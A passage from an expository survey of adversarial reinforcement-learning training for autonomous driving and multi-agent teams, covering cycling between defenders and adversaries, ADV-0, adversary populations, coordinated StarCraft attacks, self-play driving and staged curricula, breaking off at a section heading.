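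The defender's reward explains its caution. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is 1 point per second for driving in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s and 0.73 points for doing the same at 20 m/s, the minimum speed. Thirty seconds at minimum speed therefore earn 22 points before discounting, while a crash after three seconds, the typical outcome before retraining, earns less than 3. Overtaking ends the episode, so the defender earns nothing more. Doreste and colleagues suggest lowering the collision penalty to encourage faster driving, but they did not test this. They also did not report how the retrained defenders drive behind an ordinary car. If the defenders still keep to 20 m/s there, they have reached a zero failure rate by driving a third below their top speed on every trip.

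The original defender also crashed in 39% of episodes when the front car chose its manoeuvres at random. Random opponents were mostly harmless in the robot games of Gleave and colleagues, but here much of the weakness came from training behind a single type of driver. The cars also started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart, far closer than real cars travel at such speeds.

A third single-round study adds little firm evidence. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2025) first trains a driver with PPO among rule-based cars on a four-lane highway, then trains an adversary with TD3 to make that driver crash, and finally trains a new "robust" driver with PPO among the adversaries. Over 100 test runs with adversaries on a three-lane highway, the robust driver earned more reward and lasted longer than the original. The paper presents these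 results only as graphs. Longer survival could again mean slower driving, and the test did not include ordinary traffic. The adversary received a full point when only the driver it attacked crashed and half a point when both cars crashed, so it was still rewarded for ramming.

### Why more rounds can go in circles

Repeating the procedure seems the natural remedy for a defender that has met only one adversary, but it can fail even when every step works perfectly. Take two possible defenders and two possible adversaries, with these illustrative collision rates:

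| | Adversary X | Adversary Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 2% | 20% |
| Defender B | 20% | 2% |

For example, adversary X might cut in sharply, and adversary Y might brake without warning. Defender A watches the next lane and follows the car ahead closely, while defender B leaves a larger gap and pays less attention to the next lane.

Suppose training starts with defender A. The adversary's best response is Y, which raises the collision rate to 20%. The defender's best response to Y is B, which lowers the rate to 2%. The adversary then switches to X, the rate returns to 20%, and the defender goes back to A. After two rounds, both sides are where they began. An attacker can still make either defender crash 20% of the time, but a developer who looks only at the retraining steps sees repeated success, because each step cuts collisions by 90%.

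A mixture does better. Let the defender use A on a share $q$ of trips and B on the rest, choosing at random before each trip. Its collision rates are

$$\text{against X: } 2q+20(1-q)=20-18q, \qquad \text{against Y: } 20q+2(1-q)=2+18q$$

The two rates are equal at $q=\tfrac12$, where both are 11%. Any other share makes one of them higher, so the even mixture has the lowest worst-case rate of any mixture of these two policies. However, an adversary that can tell from the first few seconds which policy is driving will choose its attack accordingly and bring the rate back to 20%.

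The cycle arises because each side trains only against the opponent's latest policy. Fictitious self-play, which Ma and colleagues used, avoids this by taking earlier opponents into account. A defender that trains against X and Y together might also find a third policy that both watches the next lane and hangs back, with perhaps 5% collisions against either. Alternating training doesn't reward finding such a policy, because the defender faces one opponent at a time and can learn to avoid every collision with that one.

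Developers can detect a cycle by keeping every past adversary and testing each new defender against all of them. In the example, these tests would show the failure rate against X rising from 2% to 20% in the same round that the rate against Y fell.

### Changing the adversary as the defender learns

ADV-0, described in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), is the most developed traffic system of this kind. It updates the adversary at regular intervals while the defender continues to learn. It runs in MetaDrive on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded urban traffic. The defender earns reward for progress and speed, gains 10 points for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for a collision or for leaving the road. The adversary is trained to minimize the same total, so the game is zero-sum except for a constraint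 that keeps the adversary's driving plausible.

That condition comes from a neural network, the *generator*, which has learned from recorded traffic to propose paths that a car might take in a given scene. If $G_{\text{ref}}(Y)$ is the probability that the original generator gives to path $Y$, and $J(Y)$ is the defender's return when another car follows that path, the ideal adversary chooses paths with probability

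$$G^*(Y)\ \propto\ G_{\text{ref}}(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the balance between plausibility and harm. Suppose an ordinary path has probability 99% and leaves the defender with 50 points, while a sharp cut-in has probability 1% and leaves the defender with 40. The adversary cuts in about 3% of the time at a temperature of 10 and 60% of the time at a temperature of 2. A path that no recorded driver would take has a probability near zero, so it stays rare even if it would do great damage.

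Nobody can list all possible paths, so ADV-0 trains the generator towards this ideal through comparisons:

1. For each scene, the current generator proposes 32 paths for one chosen car.
2. A quick geometric calculation lays each path over up to five recent paths of the defender in the same scene. It checks for overlaps and progress and estimates the defender's return, without running the simulator.
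3. The algorithm forms pairs of paths that differ clearly both in estimated return and in position. In each pair, it labels the path that is worse for the defender as the preferred one.
4. It adjusts the generator to make preferred paths more likely.

The adjustment reduces the following loss, where $Y_w$ is the preferred path, $Y_l$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

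$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w)}-\log\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

The loss falls when the current generator $G$ favours the harmful path more strongly than the original generator did. Only the order of the two paths matters, so the estimated returns can be inaccurate as long as they rank paths correctly. The ranking was checked by running 12,800 candidate paths through the simulator with a defender that could react. When two paths clearly differed, the quick estimate ranked them correctly 80% of the time. The attacks it selected left the defender with 29.9 points on average, compared with 27.6 for the most harmful candidates and 43.2 for randomly chosen ones.

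When the defender trains, the algorithm draws one of the 32 proposed paths, with harmful paths more likely to be drawn, and a car follows it. The whole path is fixed before the episode starts, so the adversary cannot respond if the defender dodges. In this respect it is weaker than the adversaries of Sharif and Marijan or Doreste and colleagues, which choose a new action at every step.

The defenders trained on 400 scenes and were tested on 100 others. The next table gives collision rates averaged over six learning algorithms, each with five training runs. CAT is an earlier method that selects paths by their probability of causing a collision. SAGE is another generator of dangerous scenes, which none of the defenders trained on.

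| Defender trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Heuristic attack | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed generator | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Full ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

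Full ADV-0 did best in every column, including against adversaries other than its own. It also improved clean performance, which the single-round studies did not measure. The attacks probably add variety for a defender that would otherwise see the same 400 recordings repeatedly. However, these defenders are still far from safe, colliding in about one scene in six when nobody is attacking. On SAGE, the one adversary that was new to all of them, updating the generator lowered the collision rate by only 0.7 percentage points, much less than the variation between training runs.

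The ADV-0 column also understates the threat. Its figures match those the paper gives elsewhere for an adversary whose generator had not been updated. The full method's average reward fell from 44.6 to 43.5 against an adversary with an updated generator.

A separate experiment with TD3 gives better evidence that the adversary has to keep changing. One version of the method compared paths only once, against the initial defender, and kept the resulting generator throughout training. Its defenders collided in 37.8% of test scenes, compared with 34.4% for defenders trained only on recorded traffic and 25.5% for defenders trained with regular updates to the generator. The fixed adversary had learned to exploit the initial defender's weaknesses and kept attacking them after the defender had overcome them.

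*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also tests defenders on dangerous scenes picked from real recordings. When the surrounding cars could react, defenders trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of episodes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic. A near miss counts only if no collision follows, so a lower rate could reflect more collisions, and the paper does not give collision rates for these scenes. The ADV-0 defenders also kept larger time margins and braked more smoothly, which supports the claim that they drove more safely.

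### What the ADV-0 guarantees assume

Two theorems accompany these results. According to the first, training converges to a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. The proof shows that each update shrinks the distance to the solution by at least the discount factor $\gamma$. This would rule out cycling, but it applies to an idealised game in which

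- the adversary finds its exact best response at every update,
- the defender's policy improves exactly as the theory requires, and
- a term for the adversary's departure from normal driving enters the values on which both sides act.

The actual algorithm meets none of these conditions. It samples 32 paths, estimates their effect with a geometric shortcut, trains the defender with ordinary reinforcement learning and leaves the extra term out of the defender's reward. The theorem's adversary can choose a new action at every step, while the algorithm's adversary chooses its whole path in advance. The paper includes the caveat that the theorem applies to the ideal game, which the algorithm approximates. The practical evidence for stability is that none of five 2-million-step runs broke down.

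The second theorem gives a lower bound on the defender's return in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the return against the adversary, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $D$ measures how far the adversary's choice of paths departs from the original generator's. The bound seems reassuring because it implies that, when $D$ is small, a defender that does well against the adversary must also do well on the road.

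In practice the bound guarantees very little. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $\sqrt D$ is about 140 times $V_{\max}$, so a departure of only $D=0.01$ subtracts 14 times the largest possible return, which is more than the defender could ever lose. The proof also assumes that the original generator models real traffic accurately, so the formula does not account for real drivers behaving differently. The paper describes its target as rare but plausible events, as opposed to events outside the domain of the recordings. A driver who sets out to cause a crash may well fall outside that domain, so the bound gives no assurance against deliberate attackers.

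### Weaknesses that move

An adversary can also be too narrow even when training doesn't cycle. In the simulator check of ADV-0, attacks chosen only for their likelihood of collision made the defender crash in 57% of cases, compared with 51% for attacks chosen by estimated return, but they caused other failures, such as leaving the road, in only 8% of cases instead of 21%. When ADV-0 used the collision-only measure throughout training, the finished defenders collided in 27.0% of test scenes instead of 24.0%. Developers can watch for this problem by recording failures by type, to see, for example, whether cars start leaving the road or stalling at junctions as collisions from behind disappear.

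Overcaution needs separate measurements because it lowers collision rates. Average speed, completed trips and overtaking manoeuvres would have exposed the highway defenders' strategy. The shift towards caution can be slight. After PlanTF, a planner trained to imitate recorded drivers, was retrained with ADV-0, its collision rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and it made more progress along its route. However, its penalty for straying from the desired speed rose by about a fifth, which the paper interprets as a more conservative choice of speed.

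Loss of clean performance is similarly easy to miss, because the adversary is usually present in the tests too. The retrained runner of Gleave and colleagues had this problem and still lost to a new adversary. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies attacks on teams of learning agents in games rather than traffic, likewise found that retraining shifted the weakness rather than removing it. It suggests policy ensembles, in which the defender draws on several policies so that an attacker cannot tailor its behaviour to one. The even mixture of A and B is the simplest such ensemble. Its 11% is better than 20%, but far above the 2% each policy achieves against the adversary it was trained to face.

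## Training against many adversaries

A defender that trains against one adversary at a time can cycle between the same policies without becoming more robust, as the example of defenders A and B showed. One remedy is to train it against a *population*, a set of different adversaries from which the algorithm draws opponents.

In that example, training against a population containing both X and Y would favour the all-round policy, which collides on 5% of trips against either adversary. If X and Y appeared equally often, A and B would each collide on 11% of trips on average.

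### Drawing one adversary per episode

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, turned this idea into a short algorithm, RAP (robustness via adversary populations):

1. Create one defender and $n$ adversaries, each with its own random starting weights.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one adversary, with equal probability for each. It acts for the whole episode.
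3. Record the episode. The adversary's reward is the negative of the defender's.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the defender with PPO on all of them. Update each adversary only on the episodes in which it acted.
5. Repeat with the updated networks.

Both sides learn at the same time, rather than in alternating phases with one side frozen. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using several adversaries with a robot learning to walk east in a strong wind. A single adversary that always blows from the north teaches the robot to lean north, and the robot may fall when the wind stops. With several adversaries, any that blows from the south can easily knock over a robot that leans north. As more adversaries exploit such weaknesses, the robot has to learn to walk carefully whatever the wind does.

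### Where the diversity comes from

The algorithm does not pay adversaries for being different from one another. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\phi_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the defender's weights, $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$, and $J$ for the defender's expected return. All the adversaries have the same abilities and the same goal. If each of them found the most damaging attack on the current defender, every term in the sum would be equal, and the objective would be the same as for a single adversary. Any benefit therefore comes from the way learning unfolds. The adversaries start from different weights and learn from different random samples, so they can settle on different attacks, and the defender has to cope with all of these at once. Vinitsky and colleagues say that they lack a compelling theoretical explanation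 of why multiple adversaries help.

They expect the adversaries to turn into copies of one another if the defender has only one way to fail. That is harmless, but the adversaries may also converge because one weakness is easier to find than the others. This does harm because the defender is trained to do well on average across the adversaries. If six of seven adversaries attack like Y and one attacks like X, defender B averages a 4.6% collision rate and beats the all-round policy, which averages 5%, even though X still makes B collide on 20% of trips. Training on only the strongest adversaries, an extension that Vinitsky and colleagues suggest, would give X more weight. Another option is to reward adversaries for novelty, as Cai and colleagues did with their attacker.

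A RAP population contains only the current version of each adversary. If all the adversaries dropped a strategy at about the same time, the defender could forget how to counter it. A *league* avoids this by keeping frozen copies of past adversaries in the pool.

### Results on simulated robots

The 2020 experiments used simulated walking and hopping robots, not traffic. The adversary added its own commands, up to a quarter of the robot's range, to the robot's motor commands. This is similar to how Ma and colleagues disturbed a car's steering and acceleration, so it represents simulator errors better than it represents other road users.

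Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether the defenders had learned more than the habits of their own opponents by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in random seed. Defenders trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while defenders trained against three did well against nearly all of them. A developer who has already run the experiment several times can do this test without extra training, and it would work equally well for cars.

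The next table gives rewards averaged over ten training runs for robots whose body parts had unfamiliar combinations of friction. The last column is for robots that trained with randomly varied friction and mass but no adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
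| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population helped a great deal on one robot, moderately on another and hardly at all on the third. Random variation did best on two robots but badly on Half-Cheetah, where the policy had specialised in slippery ground at the expense of other conditions. Any method that trains for average performance can fail this way, including training against a population whose adversaries are drawn with equal probability.

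On Hopper, performance rose as adversaries were added, up to three, and then tended to decline. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of experience constant, so each adversary in a population of ten would learn from a tenth of it. They suspect that large populations contain undertrained adversaries, which the defender learns to exploit, but they did not establish this. Adding adversaries did not increase running time, because the computer can process them all together, but memory ran out beyond eleven.

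### Varying the number of hostile teammates

RAP trains one defender against one adversary in each episode, but in a team of connected vehicles, the number of compromised members may be unknown. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) introduces RADAR, a method that varies this number during training.

Each of the $N$ agents has two policies, a *protagonist* that works for the team and an *antagonist* that works against it. Every training phase starts with an antagonist ratio $R$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. In each of the next ten episodes, $RN$ randomly chosen agents, rounded up, act as antagonists. For example, 16 agents and a ratio of 0.3 give five antagonists. Protagonists and antagonists learn in alternate phases.

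A changing team size makes it harder to work out how much each agent contributed to the result. Many centralised value networks need a fixed number of inputs. RADAR instead estimates the team's value as a sum of individual values, which works for any number of agents:

$$\sum_{i\in \text{protagonists}} Q_i \approx \frac{N_{\text{pro}}}{N}\,G$$

$G$ is the protagonists' return and $N_{\text{pro}}$ is the number of protagonists. The fraction scales returns to the size of the team so that episodes with few antagonists don't dominate learning.

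Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in a predator-prey game and a simulated factory, both on grids. As in traffic, one hostile agent in the factory can block a path for everybody, because agents travel between machines along conveyor belts and can share a position only at certain hubs. Antagonists from separate training runs replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the team. Other tests replaced half the team with cooperative agents it had not trained with. Each method's score was its result in the worst of these cases.

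RADAR had the best worst-case score in three of the four settings and matched the leading methods in the fourth. Standard cooperative training did especially badly in the factory with 16 agents, even though a larger team should have more spare capacity to make up for a failure.

Fixed ratios were less dependable. In the factory, training with half the agents as antagonists did worse on average than training with none when there were four agents, but clearly better when there were 16. When a lone protagonist trained against a team of antagonists, performance improved fastest at first, then fell as the antagonists learned to keep the protagonist from making any progress.

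The drawback was slightly worse cooperation with unfamiliar agents in three of the four settings. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the extra training with antagonists. The rule that rounds up the number of antagonists may contribute, because it puts at least one in almost every training episode. A traffic version should deliberately include some episodes with no adversary.

### Evolved and coordinated attackers

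A population of many attackers can still omit a whole type of attack. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using six StarCraft battles. In their tests, an attacker can override the actions of the defending team's units for a limited number of time steps. The nearest equivalent in traffic is an attacker who briefly takes control of cars in a platoon.

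Lee and colleagues include ROMANCE (Yuan et al., 2023) in their comparison. They describe it as an extension of RAP that uses an evolutionary procedure to generate varied attackers. These attackers target one unit at a time and make it take the action with the lowest estimated value. The rest of the team can learn to compensate by healing or shielding the victim.

The Wolfpack attack is aimed at that compensation. It first overrides one randomly chosen unit, then estimates which teammates would change their behaviour most in response, and overrides those teammates for the next three steps. Each overridden unit $i$ takes the action

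$$\tilde a^i=\arg\min_{a}\ Q^{tot}(s,a,\mathbf a^{-i})$$

where $Q^{tot}$ is the estimated value for the whole team and $\mathbf a^{-i}$ stands for the other units' actions. A network that predicts the next moments of the battle helps to choose when to strike. WALL is the name for training a team against this attack.

The table gives average win rates over the six battles, with five training runs for each method. The attackers in the tests came from different random seeds than those in training.

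| Team trained against | No attack | Random actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random actions | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| One learned adversary | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Population (RAP) | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

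Training against a population of adversaries instead of one raised the average win rate in every column, although the six-point gain against Wolfpack is within the variation between runs. Evolved attackers added almost nothing against Wolfpack, and both methods did slightly worse against it than a team trained against random actions, which take far less computation to generate. Only training against coordinated attacks brought the win rate above 90%. Lee and colleagues designed both the Wolfpack attack and WALL, the defence against it, so the last column favours WALL. However, WALL also did best against the two kinds of attack it had not trained on.

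Teams became more robust when the first victim was random than when the attacker picked the most damaging one, so the most damaging attacks were not the best for training. In a battle with eight defending units, training worked best with three follow-up victims and got worse with four.

### Attacks on cooperation itself

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also changes the adversary's goal. The attackers in ROMANCE and WALL look for actions that the defending team's network rates as bad. Those ratings are unreliable for actions the team rarely takes, and the resulting attacks often just make units move back and forth. The attackers in the newer method, IBAL, instead try to stop one part of the team from influencing another.

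At the start of each episode, IBAL splits the team at random into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$. It measures the influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For observations $o$, actions $a$ and the history $\tau$, this has two parts:

$$I(o^{G_1}_{t+1};a^{G_2}_t\mid a^{G_1}_t,\tau_t)+I(a^{G_1}_t;a^{G_2}_t\mid\tau_t)$$

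The first part is large if the actions of $G_2$ affect what $G_1$ sees next. To reduce it, the attacker zeroes the most informative entries in the units' observations, which in practice hides the two groups from each other. The second part is large if the groups coordinate their actions. To reduce it, the attacker sometimes replaces the actions of $G_1$ with those that depend least on $G_2$. In the StarCraft examples, the affected units retreat from the fight.

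Lee and colleagues tested the trained teams mainly in StarCraft battles, and also in a game in which agents gather food together. Teams trained with WALL performed much worse under the new attack, while IBAL teams also did well against Wolfpack and evolved attackers. IBAL teams coped better than other teams when one unit was disabled from the start, winning 88.4% of the eight-unit battles and 88.7% of battles in a second scenario with mixed units. This suggests that a platoon may benefit as much from practising with members that drop out or lose sight of one another as from practising with members that attack. None of these papers has yet shown that the result carries over to vehicles.

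### Whether a population is worth its cost

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) directly compares one adversary, a population and a league in an abstract resource-sharing game. Six agents play for 100 steps, and at each step every agent either claims or yields one unit of the resource. A lone claimer gets all of it. If several agents claim, a fraction $c$ goes to waste and they share the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received least so far. A fair team takes turns, which a selfish *free-rider* can exploit by claiming when the others yield. This resembles a merge where polite drivers keep giving way to one pushy driver.

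The team defends itself by contesting the free-rider's claims. If one agent contests a claimed unit, its share of that unit rises from 0 to $(1-c)/2$, and the free-rider's share falls from 1 to the same amount. The team does not know how many free-riders there are, and contesting wastes resources if there are none.

Savcı measures exploitation by the share that free-riders obtain, divided by their fair share:

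$$\rho=\frac{\text{free-riders' total}\,/\,\text{everyone's total}}{\text{number of free-riders}\,/\,N}$$

A value of 1 means the free-rider took a fair share. With six agents and one free-rider, a value of 6 means the free-rider took everything. After training, Savcı froze each team and trained a new free-rider to exploit it.

The comparison covered a single free-rider that learned alongside the team, a population of four such free-riders with one drawn per episode, and a league. It used five training runs at each of two levels of waste. At $c=0.3$, all three schemes averaged about 1.48, so a lone free-rider got about 25% of the resource instead of 17%. At $c=0.5$, the averages ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, and the differences were within the statistical uncertainty. Teams trained against a fixed free-rider that always claimed did worse, at 1.90 and 2.03. In this game, training against adversaries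 that adapt mattered more than how many there were.

A simpler scheme could need far less training. The league took 13,200 updates, in six rounds of 1,200 for the team and 1,000 for a new free-rider, while the population scheme took 3,000. However, five runs are too few to show that the schemes are equally good, and Savcı did not compare them at the two higher levels of waste. Savcı also reports that, at low waste, the results of training against a single adversary varied with the random seed, and recommends the league for consistency.

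These findings are consistent with those of Vinitsky and colleagues if the value of a population depends on how many different ways there are to fail. The free-rider can decide only when to claim, so one adaptive adversary may find most of the possible failures. A car can be hit from behind, forced off the road, boxed in or delayed, which leaves more room for adversaries to specialise. A reasonable way to limit computation is to start with a single learned adversary, test the defender against adversaries from other training runs, and train a population only if the defender fails that test.

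A team trained in a league can still be vulnerable to simple strategies. Savcı also tested the league-trained team against a free-rider that claimed at every step, regardless of the response. At the four levels of waste from 0.3 to 0.9, its exploitation scores were 1.28, 1.72, 2.29 and 3.93. At 0.9, it took about two thirds of the resource. A free-rider trained against the same kind of team scored only about 1.2 at that level, because it had learned to avoid being contested and mostly claimed near the end of the game. The team had learned to deter opponents that respond to consequences, which the constant claimer did not. On a road, a driver who ignores all warnings might likewise defeat a car trained only against attackers that respond to consequences. Simple scripted adversaries are therefore worth keeping in the training pool alongside learned ones.

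Training against more adversaries also cannot fix an unsuitable reward. Savcı used the same league training on teams with three other published fairness rewards. None of these teams was both efficient and hard to exploit once waste rose above the lowest level. With one of the rewards, teams often settled on always claiming, which wasted a fraction $c$ of everything even when there was no free-rider. Doreste and colleagues' highway defenders similarly avoided crashes by always driving slowly.

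### Self-play at large scale

Driving research also gets varied opponents from *self-play*, in which the policy being trained controls the other cars too, so the traffic improves along with it. The best-known result comes from Gigaflow, a self-play driving system. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road).

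Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used much less computing power. They trained for a day on one graphics processor, with scenes from the Waymo recordings and up to 64 cars per scene. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of cars reached their destinations, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The scenes last only nine seconds, so this is roughly one collision per car for every half hour of driving. In both cases the surrounding cars ran the same policy as the car under test, so these figures measure clean performance among cars that drive the same way.

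Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu tried to build a system like Gigaflow for their own city. They placed 32 vehicles at a time in small areas of a detailed map of Tartu, and one shared policy controlled most of them. Each controlled vehicle received its own randomly drawn reward weights, which the policy could see. Some weights made a vehicle do almost anything to avoid a collision, while others made it focus mainly on staying in the centre of its lane. One network can therefore produce many kinds of driver and train on all the experience, whereas RAP has to divide the experience among its adversaries.

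The test took place in CARLA, among cars that followed other rules. On its standard test routes, the better of two Tartu policies scored 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The comparison is not a clean test of self-play, because Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and used a network about ten times larger. The causes of failure are more informative:

- *Red lights.* Of 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, about 84% arose because CARLA and the training simulator define running a red light differently. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which had carried no penalty in training.
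- *Stop signs.* The reward did not include stopping at them. In 62% of 117 violations, there was nobody to give way to. In 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.
- *Deadlock.* The car sometimes pulled out to pass another vehicle while a third was approaching. Both braked, and then neither moved.

The deadlocks matter most for robustness. Two copies of one policy can learn a shared way to resolve a standoff, but an unfamiliar agent may not know it, and an adversary trying to hold up traffic could refuse to follow it. Collisions were less of a problem. Over three sets of routes, the better of the two policies on this measure collided with other vehicles 15 times, a rate broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

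Whether self-play beats training a single car among simpler traffic depends on the test. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from a team at the car maker Xiaomi EV, describes a driving policy that can train either way. By default, only one car learns. Most of the vehicles around it follow a standard car-following rule, a few may brake sharply in front of it, and pedestrians repeat recorded movements. In self-play, the policy also drives some of the other vehicles. The team found little benefit from self-play on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded trips, and attributed this to the benchmark's background cars, which follow the same kind of rule. The team still uses self-play for policies that will drive on real roads, because real drivers respond to the car in ways that rule-based and replayed traffic does not. A test with rule-following traffic cannot show whether self-play helps a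 policy deal with people or attackers.

### Competent traffic and hostile traffic

Drivers in self-play may be selfish, but they do not gain from another car's failure. A collision penalizes both drivers, so as the policy improves, the dangerous situations it could learn from disappear from its training. In the training by Cornelisse and colleagues, cars crashed often at first, but the crashes were random and soon stopped. Long training alone does not solve this problem, since the robots that Gleave and colleagues defeated had also trained at length in self-play.

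Random reward weights make drivers more varied but do not reverse their incentives. In the Tartu system, a driver that collides at speed $v$ loses $C(1+0.1v)$ points, where $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. Suppose that a driver at 10 m/s can reach one extra waypoint by forcing its way through a gap, with a 50% risk of a collision. The expected loss is $C$ points, so the manoeuvre is worthwhile for drivers with $C$ below 0.25, which is a quarter of them. The defender will therefore meet reckless drivers, but no value of $C$ gives a driver a reason to seek a collision that brings it no other benefit, let alone to set a trap in which two other cars hit each other.

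Cornelisse and colleagues make a related distinction between *nominal* agents, which should drive normally, and stress-test agents, which should reliably produce realistic near-collisions. Developers cannot tell a fault in the car under test from simulation noise if nominal agents crash by accident, and they will find no faults if stress-test agents drive too well. A defender needs to train with nominal agents to learn to share the road and with stress-test agents to learn to survive an attack.

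The Tartu scheme could in principle supply both if $C$ were allowed to fall below zero for a small share of drivers. Those drivers would be rewarded for collisions, and the same network would learn to control them. They would probably begin by ramming, as Wachi's pure attackers did, so they would also need a penalty for their own crashes and a check that the defender could have avoided the collision.

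## Adding adversary types in stages

A defender trained against a population faces every adversary from the first episode, when it can barely drive. An *incremental curriculum* adds adversary types or strengths in stages, so the defender faces each adversary when it is skilled enough to learn from it.

### Why the order matters

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing outcomes. If the defender crashes whatever it does, no action looks better than any other. If it always gets through, it has nothing to correct. The *learnability score* covers both cases. For a defender that succeeds in a share $p$ of episodes against some adversary, the score is

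$$p(1-p)$$

This is the variance of an outcome that counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Twice the score is the chance that two episodes against the same adversary end differently. Here are three adversaries with illustrative success rates:

| Adversary | Success rate $p$ | Score | Chance that two episodes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars that box the defender in | 0.02 | 0.020 | 4% |
| A car that brakes suddenly | 0.50 | 0.250 | 50% |
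| A car that dawdles in front | 0.95 | 0.048 | 10% |

Pairs of episodes with different outcomes are about 13 times as common against the braking car as against the two cars that box the defender in. The low score for the boxing cars reflects the defender's current ability and may rise once the defender has learned to brake and steer under pressure.

The score cannot separate skill from luck. An adversary that rams the defender without warning in half of all episodes gets the maximum score, although the defender can learn nothing from it. The score also counts only success and failure, so it misses that a defender that always crashes can still learn to get further before crashing if the reward also depends on progress.

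*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) gives evidence of how an overpowering adversary affects training, though in simulated robots rather than traffic. One method it tests, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, trains a robot while an adversary pushes it with external forces. A two-legged walker earned 2,301 points after ordinary training and 123 after training with this adversary. A simulated lunar lander fell from 265 points to 28. Rewards collapsed in four of the five tasks, even though Song tried several settings and kept the best. Adversarial training does not always cause such a collapse, since two methods whose adversaries altered the robot's own actions stayed fairly close to ordinary training in all five tasks. Training sometimes collapsed in the same way for Ma and colleagues' simulated car.

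Song's alternative is a *genetic curriculum*, which collects scenarios where the current policy fails and recombines parts of them into new ones. The new scenarios share sections, so a skill learned in one helps in the next. Robots trained this way were two to eight times less likely to fail than ordinarily trained ones. This result partly qualifies the learnability score, because the curriculum is built from scenarios that the policy has just failed. A scenario that looks hopeless by itself can be useful if the robot practises on similar ones.

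### A staged procedure

Developers can change the strength, type and number of adversaries in stages. A stronger adversary requires the defender to improve a skill it already has, while a new type may require a different skill. Additional adversaries block escape routes and make it harder to tell which agents are hostile. If developers change only one factor at a time, they can trace a setback to its cause.

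A procedure for adding types could run as follows, with illustrative thresholds:

1. List the adversary types, discard attacks that no action could avoid, and measure the defender's success rate against each remaining type.
2. Start with the type that has the highest learnability score.
3. Fix the test for moving on before training begins. The defender might have to succeed in 80% of 500 new episodes, with clean performance at most two percentage points below its starting level.
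4. When the defender passes, measure all the success rates again and add the type that now has the highest score.
5. Keep replaying ordinary traffic and earlier types, for example in half of all episodes.
6. After each stage, test the defender against every earlier type, using both the stored adversary and a new one trained against the current defender. If a success rate has dropped below the threshold, train on that type again before continuing.

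In the example, training would start with the braking car. The dawdling car already passes the test, so it goes straight into the replayed set. If practice with the braking car raised success against the boxing cars from 2% to 20%, the boxing cars' score would rise from 0.020 to 0.16, and they would come next.

The rechecks add a lot of computation to this procedure. Five types require 15 checks over five stages, and each check includes training a new adversary. Drawing adversaries from a fixed population avoids these checks, but uses many early episodes on attacks that the defender cannot yet survive.

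### Raising the strength

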